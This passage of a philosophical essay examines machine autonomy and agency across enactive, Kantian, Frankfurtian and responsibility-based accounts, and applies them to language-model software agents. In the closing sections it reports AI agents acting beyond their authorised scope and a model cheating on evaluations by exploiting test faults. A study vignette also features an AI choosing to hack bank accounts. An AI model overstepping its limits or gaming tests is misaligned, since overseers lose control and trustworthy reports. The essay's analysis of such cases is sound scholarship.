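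As a proof of concept, they describe a simulated bacterium that Tschantz and colleagues built in 2020. The program chose between swimming and tumbling on these principles and found its way towards food. But its makers had given it the preference for rising levels of food. The simulation therefore shows how a system can act on a norm, but not how it could acquire one.

Critics also doubt that the mathematics suits living things. Some argue that a system which always returns to the same range of states forgets its history, while growth and learning change organisms permanently. Others have shown that, for a class of simple systems, the equations assume symmetrical interactions with the environment, whereas agency requires the agent to alter the terms of that interaction. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a model can simplify, so a real system may break the model's assumptions for a while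 and still fit the model over the long run. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models they have in mind.

### Designing for norms of a machine's own

Roboticists have tried to give machines something like needs. Froese and Ziemke discuss Domenico Parisi's robot, which has two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs influence what the robot does, but they think it is at best a metaphor to say that it drinks because it wants to stop being thirsty. Adding a "value system" of this kind just makes the connection between sensors and motors more complicated, and the values still have meaning only for an observer.

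They propose two principles for designers instead. The first, constitutive autonomy, is that engineers should create the conditions in which a system can generate and sustain its own identity while at risk of losing it. The second, adaptivity, is that the system should regulate its interactions with the environment to avoid situations in which it would break down. The designer would then set up the circumstances from which values could emerge, without writing the values.

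Froese and Ziemke present these only as necessary conditions, so a machine that met both might still lack a perspective of its own. They admit that building a fully metabolising artificial agent is impractical and perhaps impossible. They want to understand living minds, and they accept that the shortcomings of present robots might not matter to an engineer who just wants a useful machine.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) compare the enactive ideal with the main methods of AI. They usefully separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the criteria it uses come from the system itself.

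| Method | How far does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Not at all; it needs people's labels | The labelled examples |
| Symbolic planning | It checks whether a condition holds | A goal that someone specified in advance |
| Feedback control | It continuously measures its distance from a target | A target that someone set |
| Reinforcement learning | It judges whole courses of action by what they led to | A reward function that someone wrote |
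| Intrinsic motivation | It can also reward itself, for example for getting better at prediction | Partly its own experience, within a scheme that someone designed |

On the first question, Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning marks a significant shift, because it takes the later effects of an action into account. They see much less progress on the second question. The reward still comes from outside the agent, and even with the methods in the last row, autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

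They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as possibilities. Battery state seems the weakest candidate, because people can recharge a dead robot. Hardware damage is more like injury, but a robot that only avoids damage doesn't produce its own parts. Learned competence may be the most promising, at least for those who accept norms based on habit. A neural network that keeps learning can lose old skills as it learns new ones, so it might have to keep practising a skill to keep it.

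### Whether a machine could ever qualify

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. They argue that any agency machines seem to have belongs to the people who made them. Claus Emmeche took a similar view in the same 2007 journal issue as Muntean and Wright, calling robots only quasi-autonomous because they depend on humans and on the society that produces robots.

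Soto and Sonnenschein rely partly on the argument from precariousness, and add that a machine couldn't maintain or reproduce itself or make its own hardware. They also give two further reasons. First, organisms come from earlier organisms and carry the results of a long evolution, unlike flames, which arise spontaneously. Second, they hold that an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular molecules that perform them, whereas a hammer can be made of many substances and software can run on different computers.

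The point about history can't be a strict requirement, because the first cells had no living parents. Either those cells were agents without the right ancestry, or agency appeared in later cells that worked the same way. The point about material shows that known organisms depend on their chemistry, but it doesn't rule out a self-producing network made of other material. Moreno and colleagues took the opposite view, that if people built a truly autonomous system, the fact that it was alive would matter more than the fact that it was artificial.

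In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) also ties agency to self-maintenance. He agrees that current AI systems pursue only goals that others assign, but he worries that engineers could change this, deliberately or by accident, by building machines that seek energy and reproduce. Such machines could be dangerous without being clever, as bacteria can be. He recommends engineering standards that forbid machines to harvest energy directly from their environment, and audits of energy use to detect any that do.

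Hossaini reports no machine that comes close to this, and his proposed ban would cover some harmless machines. One is the solar robot that saves its charge for the night, which collects its own energy but can't make even a simple replacement part. A rule about machines that can manufacture their own parts would fit his concern better.

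## Autonomy as acting on one's own reasons

Philosophers of personal autonomy think people govern themselves by reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against doing something. For example, someone who gives a kidney to a stranger does her own body no good, but she can usually say why she did it. Her reasons differ from the survival-based norms of a bacterium because she can ask how much her own survival should count.

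Of the six test cases, only the adult human clearly has autonomy in this sense. Some philosophers think a machine could have it in principle, while others think a machine would lack autonomy even if it weighed reasons as people do.

### Three accounts of self-government

Kant's account concerns maxims, the principles on which people act. A man who needs money might adopt the maxim of promising to repay a loan when he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the maxim could not be a law for everyone. An autonomous will acts only on maxims that could be laws for all rational beings, and does so for that reason. It is therefore both the author of the law and subject to it. As Gransche points out in *Normgiving Technology?*, a person can still follow a rule autonomously when she takes it from her society, provided she recognises it as binding on herself.

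Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account concerns desires instead of laws. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to move one to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him, so when it does, he isn't acting on the will he wants to have. A willing addict is happy to be moved by his craving. A third addict has the craving but no view about whether it should move him, and Frankfurt calls such a person a wanton. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university notes, distinguishes the freedom to have the will one wants from freedom of action, which only requires that nobody physically restrains or forces the person.

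Frankfurt was writing about free will, but Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, treats his view as a theory of autonomy. On this theory, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. Formosa calls such theories procedural because they define autonomy by how a person decides, not what she decides. Critics object that oppression can shape what people endorse. Their standard example is a 1950s housewife whose upbringing left her unable to see what was wrong with the norm that a wife should obey her husband, so she approves of it on reflection. Substantive theories avoid this problem by requiring the right values, such as respect for the dignity of every rational agent, but their defenders must show which values are right.

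Alfred Mele added a condition about how an agent came to have its values. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), quote his example of two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

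According to Mele, a person holds a value authentically over a period only if she is not compelled to hold it, except by a compulsion she arranged herself. She is compelled only if the value is "practically unsheddable", meaning that she is psychologically unable to get rid of it or greatly weaken it by choice.

| Case | Kant | Frankfurt | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper gives correct change only to keep his customers, and is content with that motive | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, if he came by his values in an ordinary way |
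| The unwilling addict | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Beth after the brainwashing | Depends on the principle she now acts on | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

### Hooker and Kim's argument

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) applied the Kantian account to AI. They thought people feared autonomous machines because AI researchers had defined autonomy as independence. A care robot that is merely independent might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. A truly autonomous robot, they argued, would not behave unethically.

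Hooker and Kim define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by causes and by reasons. A hiccup has only causes, whereas holding one's breath to stop hiccups has both causes in the brain and a reason. A machine's circuits therefore don't rule out its autonomy, any more than a person's neurons rule out theirs. They say that they can't fully defend this two-sided view and ask readers to consider what follows from it.

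Their argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent acts autonomously only if its reasons can explain what it does.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. If a reason justifies an action for one agent, it justifies it for every agent to whom the reason applies.
4. An agent's reasons are therefore coherent only if they remain consistent when everyone who has them acts on them.
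5. Ethical principles do no more than state such conditions of coherence.
6. Therefore no autonomous action is unethical, whether a person or a machine performs it.

Someone who lies merely because it is convenient fails the fourth step. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, so telling them would be pointless. The test doesn't forbid every lie. When the office workers told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank was, they were trying to avoid giving her away. Their lie would have served that purpose even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them.

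The result of the test depends on stating the reason correctly. Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren in non-emergencies to save time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would ignore sirens. A designer could disguise the policy as thousands of narrow rules, each for one route at one hour, and each rule would pass the test because it would rarely apply. Hooker and Kim reply that the ambulance's real reason is to save time, and that this general reason is the one to test.

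To pass, a machine would have to form plans of the type "if these reasons apply, do this" and work out what would happen if everyone followed those plans. Hooker and Kim regard a neural network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it, so a network would have to produce reasons as well as choices.

### From coherence to ethics

A detective who learns that a burglar needed money for the rent has explained the burglary. The burglar wanted money and believed there was some in the house, which isn't incoherent in the ordinary sense. Hooker and Kim accept that reasons can explain an action without being good or convincing. To exclude the burglar, they need the stronger requirement that his reasons hold up when everyone acts on them. That is plausible as a requirement for justifying a burglary, but much less so for explaining one. The argument seems to shift from explaining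 to justifying between its second and fourth steps.

The argument that a liar contradicts himself has a similar weakness. A liar who expects most people to be honest holds no contradictory beliefs, and Hooker and Kim agree that his lie won't make others lie. He contradicts himself only if choosing for himself means choosing a policy for everyone. Anyone who already takes a moral view of lying may accept that premise, but an amoral agent would deny it.

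Some wrongs, such as cruelty, also pass the test. Lying and stealing often work only because most people refrain from them, but someone who enjoys frightening a neighbour could go on doing so even if everyone with that taste did the same.

Hooker and Kim have a second principle for such cases, which forbids plans that interfere with another agent's plans. They argue that an attacker must accept that his victim could have the same reasons to attack him, so he would be endorsing the defeat of his own decisions. But a boxer can accept that her opponent has an equally good reason to win and still try to stop him. The principle also protects only agents that act on reasons, so it would forbid microwaving the cat only because that would interfere with the owner's plans.

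The principle gives sensible results in other cases. A robot that drags someone out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed respects her autonomy, because she planned to cross if no car was coming. But a robot that locks a man in a closet to stop him cheating on his tax form violates his autonomy, because the confinement also prevents him from doing many things that aren't wrong.

Another objection is that if unethical behaviour isn't an exercise of agency, it is unclear why anyone should hold a thief responsible for stealing. The philosopher Fritz McDonald raises this objection to Christine Korsgaard, whose Kantian theory Hooker and Kim draw on, and suggests that Kantians adopt an account of responsibility like Frankfurt's. Hooker and Kim could reply that the thief is responsible because he could have acted autonomously but failed to. That is reasonable, but it makes responsibility depend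 on having a capacity for autonomy, and a machine with that capacity could also fail to use it.

Even if the argument worked, it would offer less protection than the title suggests. A machine that gave excellent reasons for most of its actions and behaved badly in a few would not be truly autonomous by Hooker and Kim's definition, but it would still be dangerous. They distinguish truly autonomous machines from those that are merely beyond control, and want laws to ensure that independent machines are truly autonomous. Inspectors would therefore have to check a machine's reasons and whether those reasons governed its behaviour.

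### Values that engineers installed

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that engineers can always reply that future robots will have it. They therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that a robot could have every capacity people consider necessary, including emotions, self-awareness and critical reflection on its own values. They still think the robot might not be autonomous, because of how it acquired those capacities.

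Hakli and Mäkelä began with an analogy between robots and organised groups of people, such as companies. Mäkelä had argued in earlier work that it would be unfair to hold a company itself responsible, because its members gave it its purposes and it can act only through them. This argument doesn't fully carry over to robots, which can run without their makers once finished. Hakli and Mäkelä turned to Mele to explain why the makers might still matter.

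Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous to some degree.
2. An agent isn't autonomous in acting on values that it holds under compulsion.
3. It holds a value under compulsion if it can't shed the value and didn't arrange this itself.
4. Any robot needs some objective from its engineers, or it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn.
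5. The robot can't shed that objective.
6. Therefore it is not autonomous, or responsible, in what it does because of that objective.

Learning doesn't help, on their view, because the original objective, such as a reward function, guides what the robot learns.

Beth had values of her own before the dean interfered, but a new robot has no earlier values to erase. Mele addresses this kind of case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's control over its mind, because the agent had no such control yet, but Mele still says the agent is compelled to hold those values.

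Genes and upbringing shape people too, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that only some kinds of outside influence destroy autonomy, such as the manipulation of Beth. They think programming is closer to manipulation than to a normal human upbringing. They offer this to explain the common intuition that robots aren't moral agents, not to prove it.

### Implanted values and revised ones

The argument's conclusion about Beth is convincing as long as she can't escape her new values. But suppose the brainwashing wears off enough for her to question them. She discovers what the dean did, spends a year trying other ways of living, and then chooses philosophy again. The dean still wronged her, but it would be odd to say she can never again be autonomous about her work. Mele's condition allows her to regain that autonomy, because she could now shed the values.

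In a similar example from Hakli and Mäkelä, a soldier's son absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he starts to question his life, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. His father shaped his values before he could resist, much as an engineer shapes a robot's, but the son becomes more autonomous by revising them.

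They doubt that anyone could tell the same story about a robot that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics. Whether the story fits depends on how the change came about. If the robot switched because mathematics earned more of the reward its engineers had set, it kept its original objective and only found a better way to serve it, as the solar robot did when it learned a new charging threshold. But suppose a robot starts with a reward for exploring, comes to care about not hurting people, and then gives up exploring when exploring turns out to hurt them. If the new concern can override the old reward and even remove it, the fifth step is false of that robot.

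Hakli and Mäkelä say only that a robot *seems* unable to shed its preset objectives. This fits a reinforcement learner that isn't allowed to change its reward function, but it isn't obviously true of every possible robot. It also seems to conflict with their generous assumption that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt those best supported by reasons. They could say that such reflection always leaves one basic value untouched, but then they would need to explain why the same isn't true of people, who don't choose to dislike pain or to want company and can't easily stop.

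Mele's condition makes this harder for Hakli and Mäkelä to answer. As they point out, compulsion doesn't require a manipulator, so people could also be under compulsion in holding the values evolution gave them. A less strict condition would depend on how much of its character an agent can revise, and by what standards. Most adults would meet that condition, but a robot that could revise only the means to its ends would not.

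### What humans and robots share

Formosa sees strong overlaps between human and machine autonomy as well as important differences. He understands machine autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. He thinks both humans and machines become more autonomous as they govern themselves over a wider range of significant choices, and less autonomous as they hand such choices to others.

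Most theories of human autonomy include two further kinds of condition. Competency conditions cover skills and attitudes, such as the ability to imagine living differently and trust in oneself to carry out a plan. Authenticity conditions require that the values a person acts on be her own and not the product of manipulation or coercion. Formosa adds that people's autonomy deserves respect, so others need their consent for certain things. Robots are not moral agents, at least for now, so their consent is not required.

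Robot autonomy and personal autonomy have less in common than the shared word "govern" suggests. On Formosa's definition, a robot that takes over a choice is autonomous if it makes that choice without human input at the time, whereas a person also needs competence and values of her own. Someone who hacks a delivery robot interferes with its owner's aims, but he manipulates the robot in the sense that the dean manipulated Beth only if the robot has values for him to bypass.

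Formosa also argues that a robot can gain autonomy without reducing a person's. Social robots, which talk with people and respond to their emotions, could help their users reach more valuable goals, get better at governing themselves and make more authentic choices. They could also do the reverse, or leave people more vulnerable. For example, a robot may help a forgetful man live by his own plans if it reminds him of them, but perhaps not if it quietly chooses his plans for him.

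### Whether machine autonomy is only a metaphor

Gransche thinks the human and technical uses of "autonomy" have very little in common beyond the word. In his view, engineers have transferred a label from people to machines, and a machine is always heteronomous because it follows rules its designers gave it. He illustrates the difference with a car that refuses to drive to Munich because it would rather rev its engine. A car that could set its own goals and refuse the ones it was given would be useless to its owner, and he doesn't think current technology is close to producing one.

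He divides autonomy into three levels. Operational autonomy is the choice of means, such as how hard to brake. Strategic autonomy is the choice of a route or plan for a given goal. Normative autonomy is the freedom to set, accept or reject the goal itself. People can delegate the first two to a car, but he calls them autonomy only in a metaphorical sense. Like Di Paolo and Iizuka, he thinks the same is true of a machine that changes its own rules through learning.

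Gransche also says that no robot could judge a rule valid for all robots, including itself, and then decide not to follow it this time. He treats this ability to exempt oneself as a mark of human autonomy. Hooker and Kim would call this a failure of autonomy, since the agent's reasons no longer apply to everyone alike. The two positions are compatible if autonomy requires the ability to break a rule but consists in acting on rules one accepts. Even so, it would be strange to conclude that a robot gains autonomy simply by becoming less consistent.

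The word's history gives limited support to the claim that only people are literally autonomous. Gransche himself says that applying the term to persons, and not just to states, was an earlier transfer of the same kind. A word can also acquire a second literal meaning, as "mouse" did when it became the name of a computer device. If engineers define "autonomous" precisely, a robot vacuum can literally meet their definition. But as Gransche shows, it doesn't follow that the vacuum makes its own laws.

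Gransche insists on the point for a practical reason. Companies that describe a system as self-governing can make its choices seem to be the system's alone, while calling it heteronomous directs attention to whoever wrote its rules. This is close to Popa's view that responsibility stays with the people whose goals a machine serves. Gransche also worries that talk of autonomous machines may lead people to think of their own autonomy as rule-following and optimisation.

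### Autonomy as a condition of responsibility

A storm can cause a flood without being to blame for it, and so can a dam's control software. Blame requires something more than causing harm, and many philosophers think that autonomy is part of what it requires. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) explains this with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of guidance control. Their account has two conditions:

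- **Reasons-responsiveness:** the process that produces the action can recognise moral and practical reasons and act on them.
- **Ownership:** the process is the agent's own, because the agent has accepted responsibility for acting on it.

A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp meets neither condition, but someone who drives too fast because she is late meets both. She could have noticed the danger and slowed down, and she regards the decision as hers. The theory doesn't require her decision to be free of prior causes.

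An independent machine may meet neither condition, even if it has far more causal influence than a person. Autonomy in the engineering sense, as independence, concerns how much a machine did without help, while autonomy in the demanding sense, as acting on one's own reasons, bears on whether the machine could deserve blame for what it did. If it couldn't, the remaining candidates for blame are the people who built, authorised or supervised it. Battaglia notes that a person's presence isn't enough to make them responsible, since they may be unable to influence the part of the system that matters.

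Battaglia denies that machines can meet the conditions. She thinks responsibility belongs to relationships in which people make demands on each other, answer with reasons, and respond to blame by justifying themselves or feeling remorse. In her view, present systems process inputs without taking on commitments. On weapons, she concludes that it is morally wrong to give a machine authority over life and death, however advanced it is.

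Her account of ownership explains why a correct answer isn't enough. A robot might stop whenever its sensors detect a child, and so respond to one important reason, without understanding why anyone would hold it to account for failing to stop. But her claim that no machine could ever take part in such relationships goes further than her evidence, because it rests largely on what current systems lack. The roboticists in Hakli and Mäkelä's paper would promise to supply those missing features too.

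### How people assign cause and blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people's judgements change with an AI's autonomy. They recruited nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States for five experiments. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacked hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

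In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. The scores below are averages, with the user's first.

| AI's agency | What the user did | What the AI chose | Cause (user, AI) | Blame (user, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Told it to make money by hacking the bank | Only how to carry out the hack | 82, 62 | 87, 47 |
| Medium | Asked it to make money quickly | To hack the bank | 51, 80 | 50, 74 |
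| High | Told it that he wanted funds for a political campaign | To seek influence, and to hack the bank for money | 48, 78 | 49, 73 |

When the AI chose the illegal means, participants saw it, rather than the user, as the main cause and blamed it most. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses in the medium version than in the low one (69 versus 52), although it carried out the hack in both. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well did not significantly change any rating. For these participants, who chose the means seems to have mattered more than who chose the final goal, which is surprising if people think of autonomy as Gransche does.

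However, the versions differed in more than autonomy. In the low version, Brown was malicious and ordered a crime, while in the medium version he made an innocent request. People may have blamed him less because he intended no harm rather than because the AI was more autonomous. In the medium version, they also read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which could have encouraged them to treat it as a responsible agent.

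A third experiment swapped the roles. When a human received the vague instruction and decided to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 94 on average, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. They apparently held the human to a higher standard. In the fourth experiment, the story added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer an important cause, which lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

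The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had made only the vague request, his average score as a cause fell from 51 to 25. This is good evidence that attributions depend partly on how someone describes a system. The system's real structure might justify some change in the judgement, but the user had done the same thing as before and contributed no less.

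The "responsibility gap", as Matthias described it, concerns whom it is *fair* to blame. Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to it, because people still held humans causally responsible when the AI acted autonomously. But a survey can show that people blame a developer without showing that the developer deserves it, and a blame score of 74 for an AI doesn't show that the AI met Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. Carro and Lagnado say they aim to explain judgements, not recommend them. Their findings could still matter in court, since legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense, and jurors may attribute less of the harm to a user simply because a lawyer has described the software as two components.

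## Language-model agents under each account

The software agent is the hardest of the six test cases to classify. It can work for hours without help and explain what it did, yet a user sets its task and a company runs its servers. These systems also change quickly, so a judgement about the agents of 2023 may not hold for those of 2026.

### How such an agent works

The core of the agent is a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) explains that developers first train the model to predict the next word of a text. After "A cat is", for example, it might give "an animal" a probability of 90 per cent and "cute" 10 per cent. Developers then usually train it further to give answers that people consider good.

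A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a "pre-prompt" that the model receives before anything else. It lists the available tools and the commands for using them. Coscientist, a chemistry system from 2023, had tools for searching the web, reading technical documents, running code and controlling laboratory equipment. When the model wrote "GOOGLE" followed by a query, the surrounding program ran the search and returned the results to the model as more text.

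For the software agent, the process is roughly this:

1. The program sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of the session so far.
2. The model writes the next step, such as a command to run the tests.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result, such as an error message, to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it.

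Several parts of this arrangement could have a goal. The request and the instructions state goals, but a text can state a goal without having one, as a shopping list does. The model's plans go into the record, where they influence later steps. Training may also have given the model a tendency to work towards certain results whatever its instructions are. But a model without tools or a loop can't act on anything or observe the results, so the whole running system is the best candidate for something that *pursues* a goal.

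On Butlin's account, how a model was trained matters to whether it has goals. A model that has only learned to predict human text is like the program that learned to copy DQN's moves, so it would have no goal. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well where a program can check the answers. A model trained this way may have learned to run tests because doing so leads to working code, which is much closer to what DQN did.

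The six accounts lead to different verdicts on the whole system.

| Account | Is the software agent autonomous, or an agent? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly autonomous | How often people have to approve, correct or redirect its work |
| Self-determination | Anywhere from not at all to highly autonomous | Whether the record of the session counts as part of the agent |
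| Agency | An agent if predicting it by its goals is enough; disputed if it must act for reasons | Which definition of agency one accepts |
| Own goals | Not autonomous about its final goals | People set its task and the aims of its training |
| Self-maintenance | Not autonomous | Its files survive whether or not it runs |
| Own reasons | Not shown to be autonomous | Whether it can examine and revise its basic values |

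### How much people still do

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known measurements of what agents can do unaided. METR, a non-profit organisation, updates it as it tests new models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

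An agent's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. An agent could also work for a long time by solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row, without showing a horizon of more than one hour.

The time horizon also doesn't measure who set the goal. METR chose the tasks and defined success clearly enough for a program to check it, so an agent could have a very long time horizon without ever having decided what to work on.

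In May 2026 METR added a reading of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable readings above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, used a new set of tasks that included much longer ones. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

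Companies report much lower figures for their everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

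The company's November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four human hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Research tasks of four to eight human hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
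| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

On these figures, an agent working alone had an even chance of finishing a research task that would take a person roughly two or three hours, not a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, and so exaggerate what agents achieve in messier work. OpenAI's figures fit that explanation, although they come from the company itself and cover a different mix of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement.

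Success rates also don't measure how much work it takes to check the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes agents that need close supervision because work that looks finished may contain serious mistakes. A user who leaves an agent running overnight and spends the morning looking for its errors has only postponed the supervision.

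Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, based on what staff told METR, research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs this might soon change.

METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it measures usefulness rather than autonomy, because AI can speed up work while people direct every step.

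### The record and the random draw

If we first treat only the trained network as the system, without the record of the session, the software agent's self-determination score A is zero, even though the network selects every step. The network's weights don't change during the task, so its state has zero entropy and can't reduce an observer's uncertainty about what comes next.

If the record is also part of the system, the score can rise. Suppose a program has two equally good designs and the agent is equally likely to choose either. This is possible because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. The agent writes its choice in the record and keeps to it. If nothing in the environment reveals the choice, someone who knows only the environment has one bit of uncertainty about which design the agent will use in the next step. Reading the record removes that uncertainty, so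 the agent scores 1 bit, like the clock.

A random draw adds to this score only later, if the agent remembers it. This is a rather thin kind of self-rule. People sometimes stick to a choice they first made almost at random, but they can usually say why it is worth sticking to.

### Whether anything is up to the agent

The software agent fairly easily counts as an agent under Dennett's definition, because a user can predict much of what it does by assuming that it is trying to pass the tests. The three conditions for minimal agency exclude it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a test for agency that falls between these two accounts and requires neither life nor consciousness.

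They define an agent as something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. In their model, three factors always influence what is up to an agent:

- **Accessible history:** what this particular agent has learned and done.
- **Adaptive repertoire:** the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend.
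- **External environment:** everything outside it.

The agent's actions change these factors, which then influence its later actions. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open other objects.

Individual experience is essential to this model. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think single-celled organisms aren't agents, because their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, treat the bacterium as a clear case of agency.

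Coscientist fails too. It had four fixed tools and returned to the same starting state after each experiment, so it had no history to draw on. Park and colleagues' "generative agents" of 2023, characters in a simulated town, came closer. Each began with a paragraph about its identity, kept a record of what happened to it, and occasionally summarised its recent behaviour and used the summary to plan its day. After the researchers prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, and three of them invited more. Those who accepted changed their plans.

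Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters could count as real agents inside the simulation, though the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made events up. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language-model systems they examined were "not agents yet" in the real world, but that a system with Coscientist's tools and the characters' memory might be. They expected someone might build such a system before their paper appeared.

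Software agents differ on this test. One that keeps notes from project to project and writes new tools for itself has something like a history and an adaptive repertoire, but an agent that starts every session with an empty record is in the same position as Coscientist.

John Symons and Syed Abumusab argued in 2024 that philosophers should study agency in degrees and stop looking for a threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that people need a threshold because they treat agents differently from other things. They say that we rely on machines but can trust agents that understand right and wrong. However, they also count a cat as an agent, and people don't trust cats in this way. How much people can safely leave to a system seems to depend more on its reliability and values than on whether it is an agent.

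### Who sets the goals

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. It also classified the text its agents produced and found that only a minimal share was high-level planning. These agents therefore fit Popa's description of a machine that chooses sub-goals to serve a human project.

The agents may be getting more say over the means. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that these researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and that one researcher credited it with key insights. But a better training method is still a means, and OpenAI had already decided that it wanted a better model.

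In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI paused some training of its latest models while it strengthened its safeguards. Escaping control is different from having one's own goals. A delivery driver who speeds to arrive on time breaks the company's rules but still serves its purpose. A teenager who wants to leave school but attends every lesson has her own goal and remains under control.

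Cheating on tests is harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or breaking the task's rules to score better. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

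One possible explanation is that training rewarded the model for passing tests, so that became its goal instead of writing good code. The model would then resemble the vacuum that tips out dirt to collect it again. Neither the user nor the developer would have wanted it to have this goal, but the model wouldn't have chosen it either.

### Upkeep and reasons

The software agent fails the self-maintenance test because its files survive whether or not it runs. An agent that earned money and rented its own servers would contribute to its upkeep, and a developer might reasonably call it more self-sufficient, but its parts still wouldn't produce each other. More training wouldn't help either, because on the enactive view the standards behind the training come from outside the agent.

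It is harder to tell whether the agent acts on reasons. It can explain that it left a file alone because the user asked it to. But its developers trained it to produce answers that people approve of, so it may have learned to give convincing explanations that have little to do with what determined its behaviour. One could test this by repeating the task without the request. If the agent then edits the file, the request probably made a difference.

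Passing many such tests would show that the agent responds to reasons, which is one of Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for responsibility. It wouldn't show that the agent accepts responsibility for acting on them, or that it could give up a value after examining it.

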